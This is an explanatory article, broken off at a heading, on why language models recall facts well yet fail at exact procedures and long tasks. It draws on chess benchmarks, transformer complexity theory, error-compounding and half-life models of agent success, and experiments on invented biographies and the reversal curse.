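# Why strong language models recall facts well yet can fail at exact procedures and long strategic tasks

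## Recalling facts, following procedures and acting over many steps

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. These models answer a wide range of factual questions well, but they have often done much worse at applying a familiar rule without error and at tasks that require many interdependent decisions. Some of the best-known failures date from 2023 to 2025 and have largely disappeared from the newest models, while others persist. Whether a particular failure appears depends on the model, the date and how the test is scored.

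### Tokens, passes and agents

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words and seldom single letters. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model gives a text of $n$ tokens the probability $P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, with one factor for each token. From an enormous amount of text, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, since a phrase like "The capital of Mongolia is" has only one likely continuation.

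A language model writes one token at a time. In a single pass, it runs over the text so far and produces a token, which it adds to the text before running again. In most models, a pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a hard token gets no more steps of computation than an easy one.

A model can get around that limit by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before its answer. Every later pass can read these steps, much as a person doing long division reads the digits already on the paper. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early example, o1. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem,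 while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 12%.

When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, o1's score rose to 83%, and when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts, the score reached 93%. So o1 could often solve a problem it got wrong on a given try. Researchers therefore report two numbers for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k, so a model can score very well on pass@k and poorly on pass^k.

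An agent is a model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Ordinary software called the harness runs this loop, carries out the tool calls and stores notes. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's failure is therefore weaker evidence about the model itself than it seems.

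Chen and colleagues also distinguish long-horizon tasks from long contexts. A long-horizon task needs many dependent decisions or actions. A long context is a large amount of text that the model can read at once. Summarising a 400-page report takes a long context but few decisions, while a chess game may involve sixty decisions even though its record fits on one page. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

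### One game, three demands

Chess is convenient here because it contains all three kinds of task, and a program can check most of the answers.

Naming the chess opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 is an example of factual question answering. The answer, the Ruy Lopez, is short, and a model can recall it from training or look it up. A grader judges the answer once, and the grading is lenient. In the research institute Epoch AI's run of *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, a second model grades each answer in the usual way, marking it correct if it contains the right information, whatever else it says. By that standard, "Ruy Lopez", "the Spanish Opening" and a paragraph of chess history containing either name would all pass.

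Listing every legal move in a chess position is an exact procedure, a task with a fixed rule in which one wrong symbol makes the output wrong. Another example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) includes the legal-move task among its 3,500 chess questions. A program extracts the set of moves from the model's answer and marks it correct only if it matches the true set exactly, in any order. The starting position has 20 legal moves, and an answer that lists only 19 of them gets no credit.

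Results depend partly on how strict the checker is, meaning the program that decides mechanically whether an output is correct. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) used a checker that accepts several ways of writing a move, but counts an answer as illegal if it can't extract a move from it. Badly written moves made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and 0.07% of GPT-5's at a moderate reasoning setting. A simple count of illegal moves would mix these notation errors with misunderstandings of the rules.

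A chess game is scored only by its final result, after forty or so decisions. Losing the queen on move 12 can decide a game in which every other move was sound. But a long task like this also leaves more room for error than listing legal moves does, because many positions offer several good moves and the opponent blunders too. How much an early mistake matters depends on whether the task allows recovery.

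Long tasks combine planning (deciding which steps to take and in what order) with execution (carrying out those steps). *ChessQA* tests both. In the execution questions, the model receives a position and up to 15 moves and must write out the exact board that results. In the planning questions, it must find the best move in a puzzle or pick, from five options, a chess engine's verdict on who stands better. With chain of thought switched on, GPT-5 scored 97% on the eleven kinds of question about rules and board positions, which include the execution questions. It scored 40% on judging who stands better, where blind guessing gives 20%. Puzzles were the hardest category across all the models tested, with an average score of 17.4%.

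Without chain of thought, GPT-5's overall score fell from 79.3% to 44.0%. Some of the remaining errors began with a misreading of the board, such as a piece that was not there. Wen and colleagues measured the effect of these misreadings by adding a plain list of the pieces to each question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Both models are weaker than GPT-5, so the effect may not be the same size for GPT-5, but some of the errors that look like bad strategy in these tests come from misreading the board.

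Whole games of chess were even harder for the models of 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even when the models could ask for a list of legal moves. OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758, which is a beginner's level.

That result quickly became outdated. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public ranking that runs to November 2026, rates models on the chess website Lichess's scale. Each model receives the board and the moves so far and returns one move. After an illegal move it gets one retry, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

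| Player (reasoning setting) | Released | Moves legal at first attempt | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | – | 100% | 400 (fixed) | 2,003 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 86.9% | 6 | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 99.6% | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5 (no thinking) | August 2025 | 91.2% | 220 | 54 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | August 2025 | 100% | 1085 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 99.5% | 1996 | 61 |
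| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 98.2% | 1867 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 99.8% | 2243 | 13 |

The share of legal moves is a form of step accuracy, which is the share of single steps that a model carries out correctly. Small differences in step accuracy add up over a game. At GPT-4's rate, a forty-move game would include about five illegal attempts, while at GPT-6 Astra's rate, five such games would include one. Horizon length measures the same ability as the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate.

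In the table, making fewer illegal moves does not always mean playing better. The random mover never breaks a rule and plays terribly. GPT-5 at the medium setting made no illegal moves in 22 games, yet it is rated about 900 points below GPT-6 Astra, which made a few. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without reasoning training, outplays GPT-5, so general progress and long chains of thought are not the only ways to reach decent chess. The ratings are imprecise because most models have played few games, as chessbenchllm cautions. The 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon runs from 2038 to 2449, though even the bottom of that range is far above any rating in *LLM CHESS*.

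### How good is the recall?

Strong language models excel at factual exam questions. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to take it, and o1 became the first model to beat them. In 2026 the testing company Vals AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 93.18%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In that run, any question the model refused went to an older Claude model. With refusals counted as failures, the score drops to 55.56%. The drop reflects Anthropic's safety restrictions on certain subjects, so it is weak evidence about what the model can recall. Exams like this one also require reasoning, so memory accounts for only part of the score.

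Short questions about obscure facts isolate recall better, and models do worse on them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, each question in the original SimpleQA test has a single indisputable answer that does not change over time. Most also had to be questions that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered falsely. Google later released a cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, which models take without search. On this version, Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because the questions were designed to be hard, these scores do not estimate how often a model answers everyday questions correctly.

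The more current test is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026. It has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields such as law, health, business and software, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The company also reports how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it failed to get a question right. It calls this the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

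A net score combines the two by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and counting abstentions as zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon gets about 59% right and roughly 5% wrong, and abstains on the rest. Carbon's answers are therefore safer to rely on, even though Fable recalls more facts.

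An earlier version of the test shows the same habit directly in Fable 5.1. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of all questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, or about 24% of the whole test. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had slightly lower accuracy and guessed less, and the two models' net scores were level.

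How often a model declines to answer also depends heavily on its instructions. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began telling models that a wrong guess carried no penalty, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models it retested. Rates of wrong answers therefore mean little unless the prompt is also reported.

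The best models of late 2026 still miss about a third of the questions on hard recall tests, and some guess more often than they abstain. This limits the claim that strong models recall facts well, but gaps in memory are a poor explanation for failures such as illegal chess moves. Unlike the obscure facts in these tests, the rules of chess appear in countless books and web pages, and a model that plays an illegal move can usually state the rule it broke.

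### From 2023 to late 2026

The three abilities have improved at different times and by different amounts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, tries an illegal chess move about one time in eight and is rated below a player that moves at random. With reasoning models, exact procedures improved most. By autumn 2025 GPT-5 was nearly perfect on *ChessQA*'s rule questions, though it still judged positions poorly. Recall on difficult questions was also still shaky then, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found the leading models right only marginally more often than wrong on the first version of its test. A year later Gemini 4 Carbon plays chess at the level of a strong club player. Long exact work has advanced too. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified a proof that the Anthropic mathematician Levent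 Alpöge had found with Claude. Yet the best models still answered inconsistently on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions from the same month that people find easy. Open-ended work lags further behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee.

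## Theory: what one pass can compute and how errors add up

There are two theoretical reasons to expect language models to struggle with exact procedures and long tasks. First, a single pass through the model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence. Second, a small chance of error at each step compounds into a large chance of failure over a long output. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but real models and tasks often violate their assumptions.

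### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer lets every position in a text gather information from earlier positions. During training, the computer processes all positions at once, which makes it practical to learn from very large amounts of text. This parallelism also means that each layer can build only on results from earlier layers. A longer text increases the amount of parallel work in each layer but not the number of layers.

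Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, which compares a transformer with a circuit of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) a given number of them are yes. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input, and a size that grows only polynomially with the input length $n$ (like $n^3$, not $2^n$).

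The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. It assumes that, for a text of $n$ tokens, every number inside the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits. For a million tokens, about 20 bits are enough to point to any position but far too few to store the text. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can do arithmetic on numbers of this size, so each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole circuit has fixed depth. Anything a transformer computes in one pass is therefore in TC0, however well it is trained.

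Tracking objects is an example of what this might exclude. Suppose five balls of different colours lie under five cups, and a text lists $n$ swaps, such as cups 1 and 3, then cups 2 and 5. The task is to find where the red ball ends up. The natural method is to follow the ball through the list, which takes $n$ steps in a row. A quicker method is to merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then merge neighbouring rearrangements until one is left. This takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, which is ten for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so even the quicker method needs more depth as the list grows.

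David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five objects this task is as hard as any in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to $\log n$. Complexity theorists generally believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. If they are right, no transformer can track five objects through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass. With three or four objects the task lies within TC0, so the theorem doesn't rule out tracking them in one pass.

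Merrill and Sabharwal caution that the limit applies only to inputs that are long enough, and a transformer may solve the same problem easily when the input is short. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96 layers. If a few layers could do one round of merging, a network that deep could handle lists much longer than anyone would type. So the theorem is a poor explanation when a model loses track of the ball after 12 swaps. The model may never have learned a good method.

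### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought avoids the limit by letting the model write down the new arrangement of the balls after each swap. The next pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap, so its work is small and doesn't grow with the length of the list.

How much this helps depends on how long the chain is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out the effect for an input of length $n$:

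- With about $\log n$ written steps, a transformer stays within L, the problems that a computer can solve with a tiny working memory. The paper identifies no concrete reasoning problem for which so short a chain would help.
- With a number of steps proportional to $n$, it can simulate any finite automaton, which is a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The five-cup game is an automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of the balls.
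- With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one machine step per written token. The transformer uses somewhat idealised attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. The proof shows that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

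*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It shows that with $T$ written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, chain of thought greatly improved accuracy at repeated squaring and at combining permutations, which is the mathematical form of the cup game. The improvement was largest for networks with few layers, as the theory predicts.

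The same paper proves a tighter limit on the single pass when the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits, as they do on real hardware. Such a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates and cannot count properly. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't tell whether the number of yeses in a long input is odd or even. So they can't track a ball under one of two cups through a long list of "swap" and "leave" instructions, because the ball ends up under the other cup only if the number of swaps is odd. This limit doesn't depend on any conjecture, though it too applies only to long enough lists.

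### Which limits still rest on conjectures?

Under the looser assumption of $\log n$ bits, most of the limits depend on unproved statements. The table uses two more classes, NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check) and PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory).

| Problem | One pass fails on long inputs if | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through swaps | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Conjecture |
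| Solving linear equations | TC0 ≠ P | Conjecture |
| Satisfying a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NP | Conjecture |
| Planning in general | TC0 ≠ PSPACE | Proved |
| Computing a matrix's permanent | The permanent is outside TC0 | Proved for a strict form of TC0 |

The planning problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a given start to a given goal. Some instances need exponentially long plans, and theorists have known for decades that PSPACE contains problems outside TC0. These are worst-case results, and many planning puzzles are much easier. Even a polynomial-length chain of thought would not solve the general problem unless P equals PSPACE.

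The permanent of a matrix is found by picking one entry from each row and column, multiplying the picked entries, and adding up the products for all possible picks. Its row in the table combines two results. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside a strict form of TC0, in which an extremely simple procedure must describe the circuits for all input lengths. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) showed that transformers fall within that strict form.

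AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so the conjectures in the table need checking against them. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, highlights one that shows randomness adds no power to computers with a tiny working memory. That result concerns L, but it doesn't separate TC0 from any other class.

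Later in October, a new algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed lower bound on the time needed to solve 3-SAT, which is a standard form of the logical-formula problem in the table. Many hardness results assumed the hypothesis, but none of the limits on transformers above did. The algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still takes far more than polynomial time.

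In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which means that no polynomial-size circuit built from addition and multiplication can compute the permanent. The result doesn't directly apply to threshold circuits, which work on the individual bits of numbers and may be much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the result therefore doesn't separate the ordinary complexity classes, and judges that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

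Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. The proofs use diagonalisation, which builds a problem that differs from everything a given class can compute. Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this should let them avoid the "natural proofs" barrier, a result from the 1990s that explains why many older methods get stuck. The barrier is one reason nobody has proved much about TC0. A day later, after further AI proofs, Aaronson (2026) predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Such a proof would settle the table's row on logical formulas, since TC0 lies inside P, but it would leave the cup game open. None of the results Fortnow and Aaronson discuss in these posts separates TC0 from NC1, so the claim about five cups appears to be as conditional as it was in 2022.

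### Why a shift cipher is different

The depth limit does little to explain some of the best-known failures. Decoding the fortieth letter of a shift cipher requires only that letter and the size of the shift, not the earlier decoded letters. A circuit can therefore decode all the letters in parallel, using one small table for each, and its depth doesn't grow with the length of the message.

Tokens complicate this slightly because each may contain several letters. The model has to store how each token is spelled and track its place in the message. But threshold circuits are good at counting, and the spellings can be stored in another table. Even an unknown shift adds little depth, because a circuit can try all 25 shifts at once, count the common English letters in each result, and pick the result with the most. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that perfectly executes any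 instruction it receives in the form of a TC0 circuit, so a fixed number of layers doesn't prevent a transformer from following a rule of this kind. When a model decodes a shift cipher wrongly, the cause is something else, possibly a pull towards probable text.

Much the same is true of finding legal chess moves. A program can check each candidate move separately, and a board always has 64 squares, so a theorem about ever longer inputs doesn't apply. The *ChessQA* questions that ask for the board after a list of moves look more like the cup game, but their lists have at most 15 moves.

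The theory partly explains why models recall facts better than they carry out procedures. Recalling the capital of Mongolia is a look-up that needs little depth, while a long serial calculation needs more depth than one pass has. The theory can't explain why GPT-6 Astra breaks the rules of chess so much less often than GPT-4 did. If both are transformers with a fixed number of layers, the same limit applies to every pass in both models, so the difference has to come from training, longer chains of thought, or both.

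### Multiplying step accuracies

Writing the steps down solves the problem of depth but creates many more opportunities for error. Suppose a task has $t$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. The chance that the first two steps are both right is $p \times p$, and the chance that all $t$ steps are right is

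$$P(\text{success})=p^t.$$

Setting $p^t$ equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

$$t=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy $p$ | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 105 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | about 6,931 | about 1,054 | 90% |

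In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic to argue that any model that writes one token after another has a flaw that only a major redesign can remove. Every token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable ones, he reasoned, so the chance that an answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length.

Applied to every token, the argument wrongly predicts that long chains of thought will almost always fail. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens would contain no errors only about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models routinely write chains that long, and doing so makes them more accurate, as it did GPT-5 on *ChessQA*. Most tokens can't ruin an answer, since there are many ways to phrase a correct step, and the model can correct a wrong step later. The formula works better when a "step" means a decision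 or operation that has to be right.

Even then, the table also supports an optimistic reading. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the horizon ten times as long. For $p$ close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A benchmark of single steps can therefore seem to have levelled off while the tasks a model can finish are still getting much longer. Finding out how accurate single steps are, and whether earlier errors in the text make later ones more likely, requires experiments.

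Correcting errors can extend a model's horizon as much as avoiding them. If a model corrects a share $c$ of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate per step falls from $1-p$ to $(1-c)(1-p)$. A model with 99% step accuracy that corrects 90% of its errors therefore has the same horizon as a model with 99.9% step accuracy that corrects none.

In the chess ranking in the previous section, GPT-4's first attempt at a move was legal 86.9% of the time, so by the formula it had a 0.4% chance of playing forty moves without an illegal attempt. But the ranking allows one retry per move. If the second attempt were as reliable as the first and independent of it, the chance of getting through forty moves without a forfeit would be about 50%. Independence is doubtful, because a model that has misread the board may well make the same mistake again. Still, the retry makes a large difference.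 GPT-6 Astra's first attempts were legal 99.5% of the time, which gives it an 82% chance of playing forty moves without needing a retry.

The retry works because software reports to the model that its move was illegal. Many tasks provide no such signal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared transcripts of failed runs by GPT-4 with runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that had already failed. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information. So correction weakens the compounding argument most when a checker reports errors promptly, and much less when a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time.

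### The half-life model

Real tasks seldom divide neatly into equal steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found a way to apply the compounding argument without counting them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces steps with the time that a skilled human would need, and supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives

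$$S(t)=2^{-t/h},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a human $t$ minutes, and $h$ is the agent's half-life. The half-life is the same thing as the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same curve.

An advantage of the model is that it gives the same result however the task is divided. An hour's work has the same chance of success whether it is treated as one 60-minute job or six consecutive 10-minute jobs. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This explains why an agent with a one-day time horizon can't reach a two-day horizon by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

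The model also predicts how quickly the time horizon shrinks when users demand more reliability. The ratio between the horizons for 80% and 50% success is

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.322.$$

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because three tasks in a row at 80% each have about a 50% chance of all succeeding ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For that model, the half-life model predicts a horizon of 19 minutes at 80% (METR's own estimate was 15) and only 51 seconds at 99%.

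If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured, the half-life model implies that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. Even with steady exponential progress, dependable work on long tasks would therefore arrive years after the first successes.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. Their success rate on METR's tasks was about 50% at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put it near 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier failures, or the result may come from averaging over people of different abilities, since the weaker ones fail early and the results on longer tasks mostly reflect the stronger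 ones.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced the constant hazard rate with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve $S(t)=e^{-(t/\tau)^{\kappa}}$, which has a scale $\tau$ and a shape $\kappa$. A shape of 1 gives a constant hazard, and a lower shape gives a hazard that falls with time. Fits to METR's data put the shape below 1 for every model, and typically around 0.6. Agents would then do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With a shape of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about three seconds. The log-logistic curve that METR uses fits the data about as well but puts the 99% horizon roughly twenty times higher. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

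These curves also don't necessarily show how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its average success rate is 75% on 10-minute tasks, 49% on one-hour tasks and 46% on two-hour tasks. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, as if the agent became safer the longer it worked, yet the hazard is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, in general, a fitted Weibull or log-logistic curve, however precise, can't rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

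Repeated runs give more information. Under a constant hazard, success in both of two runs of a 30-minute task is as likely as one success on an hour-long task of the same kind. Zhao showed that this doubling still holds when averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length and the runs are independent given the task. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

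In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the matching length was reliably more than double. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, which include o3 and GPT-5, it was reliably less than double. This suggests a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compound. The newer release is less clear, and when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed humans on, the effect was no longer reliable for any of its ten strongest models. A matching length below double also doesn't prove that agents get worse as they go, because a task that takes a human twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao argues that researchers need to run agents repeatedly on the same task cut to several different lengths to separate the two explanations.

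## Experiments on facts and rules that models know but do not use

Deciding whether October is an even-numbered month takes one look-up in a list of twelve. Even a small transformer has enough layers for that, so limits on depth can't explain why a model that can recall someone's birthday might get wrong whether that person was born in an even-numbered month. Training is the more likely cause, but it is hard to study in commercial models because outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on. They can't tell whether a correct answer was in that data, or whether a wrong answer only means that the model never learned the birthday. Some researchers therefore train models on invented facts.

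### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small transformers from scratch on these texts, mainly a 12-layer version of GPT-2. Then they trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The training data included biographies of everyone in the test but no questions about them, so the models couldn't repeat a memorized answer.

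The questions covered four operations:

- Retrieval: what is Anya's birth date?
- Classification: was Anya born in an even month?
- Comparison: did Anya study a luckier subject than Sabrina? (Each of 100 subjects had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99.)
- Inverse search: who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton?

Even retrieval depended on how the training text presented the facts. When each person had one biography, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order, it answered more than 96% correctly. Some models could give a full birth date but not the year alone, apparently because the year always followed the month and day in the training text.

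To test classification and comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that could recall almost every birth date and 98% of the subjects, so missing facts could explain few of the errors. They trained some copies to answer directly. For other copies, half of the training examples stated the relevant fact before the answer, such as "October" before "Yes", which is about the shortest possible chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on questions about 50,000 people.

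| Task | Guessing | Trained and tested without stating the fact | Trained with the fact, tested without it | Trained and tested with the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Subject's luckiness, remainder after division by 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Who studied the luckier subject? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
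| Difference in luckiness between two subjects | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

When the model wrote down one or two words before answering, its near-random guesses about subjects became almost perfect answers. Training it to write these words down made little difference if it then had to answer directly. When it did write them down, the remaining errors came mostly from recall. In a version of the even-month task with 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and guessed after a wrong one, it would score $91.0\% + 9.0\% \times 0.5 = 95.5\%$, compared with its actual score of 94.2%.

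Allen-Zhu and Li call these weaknesses inherent to language models. The table's top row suggests they are less absolute than that, since the model did learn to classify months directly after practising on enough people. It learned very inefficiently, given that there are only twelve months, and more categories made the problem much worse. In a larger experiment, direct comparisons of the 100 subjects were still close to chance after 2.5 million training examples.

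Accuracy on inverse search stayed near zero even when the question listed every fact in the biography and asked only for the person's first name. It rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the facts came before the name.

### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues independently described the same failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). A model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. They taught existing models invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave his name no higher a probability than a random name. GPT-4 had a weaker form of the problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The curse affects facts recalled from training,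 and models can usually reverse "A is B" when it appears in the prompt.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, report similar gaps for famous texts. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Most people would also struggle to recall the previous sentence, so Allen-Zhu and Li also tested well-known Chinese couplets, which they consider easy for many high-school graduates in China. GPT-4 supplied the second line 66.5% of the time and the first line 7.3% of the time. It could recall the previous Bible verse by using a chain of thought, in which it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with the new number.

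The cause seems to be the order of words in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used invented relations to separate word order from meaning. It found that the models understood inverse relations, such as parent and child, and did about equally well in both directions once the training text contained both orders. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data for a model with a billion parameters. The model then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. The paper also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the curse with data of this kind. This contradicts the view, shared by Allen-Zhu and Li, that the curse is a fundamental limit of models that write from left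 to right.

### From small models to GPT-6

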